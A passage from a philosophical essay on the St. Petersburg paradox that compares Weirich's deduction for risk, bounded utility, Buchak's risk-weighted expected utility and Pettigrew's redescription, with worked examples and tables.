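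An infinite deduction also fails, but for a different reason under each method. If we subtract it after computing the expected utility, we get infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Counting it in every outcome makes each finite prize, and therefore the gamble, worth minus infinity. The agent would then have to refuse a free ticket that can only pay prizes, and would even prefer a large certain loss to it.

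We could try deducting more from larger prizes. To reproduce the earlier schedule worth 6 units, we would leave the first five prizes alone and reduce every later prize to 32 units, deducting 32 from the prize of 64 and 1,048,544 from the prize of 1,048,576. But Weirich treats risk as a feature of the whole gamble, so the player runs the same risk whichever prize comes up, which makes it hard to explain why risk should lower the value of a large prize but not a small one.

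That leaves the truncated gambles, each with a finite expected utility and a finite deduction. On the same schedule, the deduction for a thousand tosses is 994 units. The gambles' values approach 6 as the number of tosses grows, and we can take that limit as the price of the full gamble without subtracting one infinite quantity from another.

The limit also separates gambles that expected utility ranks equally, such as the St. Petersburg gamble and a version with every prize one unit higher. If we raise every payment in the truncated gambles by one unit, including the payment when heads never comes, the spread stays the same, and so does a deduction that depends only on the spread. The values therefore approach 7 instead of 6.

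However, the limit fits badly with comprehensive outcomes. In the thousand-toss gamble, the deduction of 994 applies to every outcome, so a player who wins 2 units has an outcome worth −992. By their own standards, 511 out of every 512 players would be worse off than if they had never had a ticket, even though the ticket was free and most of them won something. Some people might dislike volatility that much, but that is a strange view of a gift. Subtracting the 994 units from the gamble as a whole avoids this problem, because it does not imply that any particular winner is worse off.

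As the truncated gambles get longer, the deduction for risk grows without limit, so the worth of each particular result falls without limit. This happens on any schedule that gives a finite price, because the expected utility is unbounded while the value stays finite. The price of 6 is therefore not an average of the full gamble's comprehensive outcomes. It comes from an extra rule that an infinite gamble is worth the limit of its truncated versions. Weirich's best argument for comprehensive outcomes was that they make extra rules unnecessary, but the St. Petersburg gamble seems to need one.

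### What justifies the limit

Dominance supports only half of the additional rule. It implies that the full gamble is worth at least 6, but an agent could value every truncated gamble according to the schedule and still value the full one at 100. Certainty could even be a reason for the jump, since every truncated gamble has some chance of paying nothing, while the full gamble pays a prize with probability 1. People who choose A in Allais's puzzle seem to care about certainty.

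On the ordinary calculation, the tosses after the twentieth add infinitely much, even though the chance that they make a difference is less than one in a million. Limiting what each toss can add keeps the total finite. If toss n can add at most 32/2^n units, all the tosses after the tenth can add at most 16/1,024 + 8/1,024 + …, or about 0.03 units. The ten-toss gamble is worth about 5.97, so the full gamble is worth no more than 6. Together with dominance, this makes the price exactly 6.

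This argument assumes that infinitely many later tosses cannot together add more than the sum of their separate limits. The assumption is natural, but principles that hold for finitely many cases do not always hold for infinitely many. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) examined a related extension of the statistician Leonard Savage's Sure-Thing Principle. The principle implies that if two options have the same result in some case, that result should not affect the choice between them. Russell and Isaacs argue that people whose preferences give rise to the St. Petersburg paradox violate a version of the principle for infinitely many cases, and that such people cannot give the gamble any value that an outcome could have.

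Weirich's agent avoids the second problem, since an ordinary outcome can be worth 6 units. But the agent cannot use the Sure-Thing Principle to justify the limit while describing outcomes narrowly, because choosing A and D violates the principle even with only a few prizes. A and B share an 89% chance of $1 million, C and D share an 89% chance of nothing, and the agent's choice changes with the shared part. Comprehensive outcomes remove that violation by treating the shared prizes as different outcomes when they come with different risks. In the full St. Petersburg gamble, though, comprehensive outcomes have no finite utilities to which the principle could apply.

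## Capping utility or reweighting probabilities instead

Weirich's deduction needs an extra rule to assign a value to an infinite gamble. Two rival answers can give the full gamble a finite value directly. One caps utility, and the other, from the philosopher Lara Buchak, changes how much weight an agent gives to probabilities.

### A ceiling on utility

If no outcome can have a utility above 2^m, each of the first m tosses still adds one unit to the expected utility. Heads first comes after toss m with probability 1/2^m, and any prize won then counts as 2^m, so the later tosses together add one more unit. The gamble is therefore worth m + 1. A ceiling of 32, or 2^5, makes it worth 6, the same as under the earlier schedule of deductions for risk. Even a ceiling of 1,048,576 makes it worth only 21. Even with larger prizes, the gamble could not be worth more than the ceiling, because an average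 never exceeds the largest value in it.

If utility is capped at 32 units, no prize is worth 64. The prizes here are goods that would be worth 2^n units to someone whose utility had no cap.

A utility ceiling and Weirich's deduction for risk lead to the same judgment of the gamble but value certain prizes differently. An agent with a ceiling of 32 values a certain prize of 1,000 units at 32, and so is indifferent between it and a certain prize of 40. The deduction leaves the prize's value at 1,000, because a certain prize carries no risk. Weirich's approach is better here, because someone who refuses to pay 1,000 units for the gamble can still prefer a certain 1,000 units to a certain 40.

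A defender of the ceiling can hold that an outcome's value grows without limit while the utility that guides choices among gambles levels off. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe this possibility in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* and call it "pure" risk aversion. If utility approaches the ceiling without reaching it, the agent still prefers a certain 1,000 to a certain 40. This position is close to Weirich's, but it applies the agent's caution to each prize separately instead of to the gamble as a whole.

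Arrow thought that a rational agent's utility must be bounded because otherwise the St. Petersburg paradox would arise. Avoiding the paradox is not an independent reason for a bound, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects Arrow's view to the continuity axiom, a standard assumption of expected utility theory. The axiom holds that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be 1 unit, B be 2 units and C be the St. Petersburg gamble, and suppose C is worth more than any finite sum. Then any positive chance of C, with A otherwise, is better than B, while a zero chance gives only A, so no probability makes the gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. An agent who accepts the axiom for infinite gambles must therefore have bounded utility.

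Someone who faces the St. Petersburg gamble may take it as a counterexample to the continuity axiom. Some theorists reply that utility has no precise meaning without continuity. This wouldn't persuade Weirich, because he measures utility independently of gambles. Russell and Isaacs think the axiom's only merit is that it makes the mathematics easier. They see nothing irrational in preferring any chance of a trip to the aquarium, however small, to a guaranteed trip to the park.

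Russell and Isaacs have a better argument for something like a ceiling. Their character Lin values money linearly and owns a ticket to a St. Petersburg game. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate game with the same rules and to add $100. Lin spends $50 travelling to make the swap, and learns when she arrives that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket still seems worth more than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have kept it whatever the stranger's ticket had won, so she could have foreseen the loss before setting out.

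Their extended Sure-Thing Principle rules out such losses. It also rules out any endless series of prizes in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, which the St. Petersburg gamble requires. This argument does not rely on the continuity axiom. However, it will not persuade people who already violate the ordinary principle, as those who choose A and D in Allais's puzzle do when we describe outcomes narrowly.

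The main objection to capping utility is that the value of some goods does not seem to have a limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests offering as prizes experiences from Robert Nozick's imaginary Experience Machine, which can produce any pleasure the player wishes. A ceiling is harder to defend when the prize is other people's welfare. Beckstead and Thomas note that on the most natural utilitarian view, improving n lives is n times as good as improving one. They also doubt that there is a limit to how bad things can get, since another year of a miserable life does not seem less bad because many such years came before it.

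Being fairly confident in a ceiling may not be enough, either. Suppose someone is 90% confident in a ceiling and 10% confident that value has no limit, and averages the two theories' utilities using those weights. The average has no limit, because a tenth of an unlimited quantity is still unlimited. Beckstead and Thomas show that this follows whenever people treat uncertainty about value the way expected utility theory treats uncertainty about facts. They see this as a possible objection to treating uncertainty about value that way.

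### Buchak's risk-weighted rule

In an example from Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Alice and Bob both prefer $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, but for different reasons. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values every dollar equally but would rather be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory has to explain both preferences by a utility curve that flattens out. Buchak instead gives Bob a separate risk function, r, which measures how much weight he puts on the chance of doing better.

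To apply the rule, list the outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. Let P₂ be the probability of getting at least u₂, P₃ the probability of getting at least u₃, and so on. The risk-weighted expected utility is

u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

The function r never falls as the probability rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p², which makes an even chance of 100 units or nothing worth 25 instead of 50.

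The St. Petersburg gamble always pays at least 2 units. The player has a 1/2 chance of gaining at least 2 more, a 1/4 chance of gaining at least 4 more beyond that, and so on. With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth

2 + (1/4 × 2) + (1/16 × 4) + (1/64 × 8) + … = 2 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 3.

The rule also avoids the dominance problems that some deductions for risk create. It values a free one-in-a-hundred chance of 100 units at 0.01 units, whereas deducting a tenth of the variance made it worth −8.9. If every prize in the St. Petersburg gamble rises by one unit, the gamble's value under the rule rises from 3 to 4.

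But the rule fails when the prizes grow faster. With prizes of 4^n, the guaranteed minimum is 4, and the next gains are 12, 48, 192, …. Multiplying them by 1/4, 1/16, 1/64, … gives 3 each time, so the value is 4 + 3 + 3 + …, which is infinite. Changing the risk function does not help as long as r stays above zero for every positive probability, because prizes can always grow fast enough to offset the smaller weights.

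Buchak acknowledged this in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* and considered giving sufficiently small probabilities no weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her as committed to this, but Beckstead and Thomas say she suggested it without endorsing it. Suppose r(p) is zero below one in 1,000 and p² otherwise. Then only the first ten prizes count, and the gamble with prizes of 4^n is worth 4 + 9 × 3, or 31. The price is now finite whatever the prizes are, but the agent is indifferent between this gamble and one that dominates it by paying more from the eleventh toss on.

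Buchak's rule therefore can't replace Weirich's deduction unless we add a limit on small chances. It also treats risk differently. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains, Allais proposed adding a term for riskiness to expected utility, which makes riskiness good or bad in itself, much as Weirich does. Buchak holds that r measures how an agent trades a better guarantee against a better chance of something good, not a desire for more or less risk.

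### Pettigrew's redescription

Pettigrew (2015) argued in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* that ordinary expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's rule can. On his approach, as with comprehensive outcomes, the same prize can have different utilities in different gambles.

In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak considers a gamble with a 30% chance of 3 units, a 30% chance of 5 and a 40% chance of 6. Its ordinary expected utility is 4.8. Her rule with r(p) = p² gives it a value of 4.14, because it weights the three outcomes at 51%, 33% and 16%. To get the same figure from ordinary expected utility, we multiply each utility by its weight and divide by its probability. The new utilities are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, and their probability-weighted average is 4.14.

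Buchak had thought that no such method could be consistent, because two equally good outcomes could receive different utilities depending on which we listed first. Pettigrew solved this by grouping outcomes of equal utility. Buchak accepts the solution but objects to the utilities that result. In the example, winning 6 units now ranks below winning 3. The ranking also depends on where the original scale starts, although moving the zero point changes none of the agent's preferences among gambles:

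| Original utilities | Utilities after redescription | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 5.1, 5.5, 2.4 | The second |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0, 2.2, 1.2 | The second |
| −2, 0, 1 | −3.4, 0, 0.4 | The third |

Buchak concludes that the new utilities mix up two attitudes, how much the agent wants an outcome and how the agent regards risk.

The same method redescribes the prizes of the St. Petersburg gamble so that all of them are equally good. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, notes that an outcome's weight under Buchak's rule depends on its own probability and on the probability of getting something strictly better. The prize of 2^n has weight 1/4^(n−1) − 1/4^n, or 3/4^n. Multiplying the prize by this weight and dividing by its probability of 1/2^n gives 3 for every n, whether the prize is 2 units or a million.

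Buchak's objection does not apply to Weirich's comprehensive outcomes, because Weirich subtracts the same amount from every outcome of a gamble, which preserves their order. But Pettigrew's method makes the full gamble's price an average of its outcomes, which Weirich's cannot do.

Pettigrew also argued that agents who depart from expected utility estimate the worth of their options badly. Suppose one bet pays 100 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and another pays the reverse. Expected utility values both at 50, and Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² values both at 25. However the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other nothing, so the squared errors add up to 5,000 for expected utility and 6,250 for Buchak's rule. Buchak replies that the agent's estimates are worse as a set, but that the agent won't necessarily choose an option that is worse however the coin lands.

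The argument is also a problem for subtracting 25 units for risk from each bet as a whole, since this produces the same estimates. It doesn't apply to comprehensive outcomes, which include the risk. Each bet's outcomes are then worth 75 and −25, and their ordinary average is 25.

### Trading a sure thing for a long shot

Beckstead and Thomas devised a sequence of trades that tests all three answers. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then to exchange that for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 trades the chance of living another day is less than one in 10^21.

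A shorter version starts with a certain prize of 1,000 units. Each trade makes the prize ten times as large and cuts the chance of winning by 1%. After 1,000 trades, the chance is about one in 23,000. An agent must accept every trade, refuse at least one, or give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. All three answers rank gambles by a single number, which rules out giving up transitivity.

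| Answer | First trade the agent refuses |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with no ceiling | None |
| Expected utility with a ceiling of 32 | The 1st |
| Deduction for risk, on the schedule worth 6 | One of the first 69 |
| Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² | None |
| The same rule, ignoring chances below one in 1,000 | The 688th |

With a ceiling of 32, the certain prize counts as 32 units, and a 99% chance of anything larger is worth at most 31.68. The deduction instead leaves the certain prize at 1,000. But when the schedule also limits what larger prizes can add, an even chance of any prize is worth at most 16. The chance falls below a half on the 69th trade, so the agent must have refused a trade by then.

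A defender of Weirich could choose a less severe schedule, such as one that counts the first nine tosses in full whatever the prizes and limits only later ones. The agent can then accept hundreds of trades, but by that point the chance of winning is below one in 500, which is hardly cautious for someone who started with a sure thing. Refusing so late lets the agent gamble away almost any certainty, but refusing early means turning down enormous prizes at good odds.

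The refusal has an odd consequence wherever it comes. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a plan with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose we change it to save 10,000 lives with probability 9.9% and 999 lives with probability 0.1%. That seems much better, since the possible gain is 9,000 lives, the possible loss is one, and the gain is 99 times as likely. Suppose we repeat the change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller by one. After 1,000 changes, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every change is an improvement, the final plan is better than the first. Anyone who refuses to exchange a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives for a 9.9% chance of saving any number must therefore reject at least one of the changes. Someone who dislikes spread could object that each change makes the plan riskier, but nearly all the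 extra spread comes from saving more people.

Another problem with a ceiling on utility is that it can favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was good too. If it was, the world is already close to the ceiling, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. So it could be better to help only a few people, and only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true.

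Accepting every trade is also unattractive. Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who does so consistently, and who respects dominance, must value some gamble above every prize it could yield. They must also prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. A civilization with these preferences might keep spending nearly everything on research into infinite goods, however unlikely success became, instead of building a utopia it knew how to build. Weirich has to refuse a trade somewhere in any case, and accept the drawbacks, because a finite price for every version of the St. Petersburg gamble requires a limit on what tiny chances can be worth.

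### The argument from truncated gambles

Hájek and Nover's argument for an infinite price applies expected utility theory only to the truncated gambles, which have finite expectations. Restricting the theory to ranking such gambles, as Beckstead and Thomas suggest, would therefore not undermine the argument.

Russell and Isaacs state its two premises explicitly: Lin values every gamble with finitely many prizes at its expectation, and respects dominance. Without the first premise, the truncated gambles' values need not rise without limit, and on each of the three answers they do not:

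| Tosses allowed | Expected utility | With a ceiling of 32 | After the deduction for risk | Buchak's rule, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.59 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.77 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.97 | 5.97 | 2.98 |
| No limit | Infinite | 6 | 6 | 3 |

With prizes of 4^n, the truncated values under Buchak's rule do rise without limit, by about 3 units per toss. Hájek and Nover's reasoning then implies an infinite price, even though the agent is risk-averse. The ceiling and the deduction block the argument for these prizes too.

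Hájek and Nover's argument therefore works against people who accept expected utility for every finite gamble, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept it. On the schedule that makes the gamble worth 6 units, Weirich first disagrees with them at the sixth toss, where he counts a 1/64 chance of 64 units as adding half a unit to the gamble's worth and they count it as adding a whole unit.
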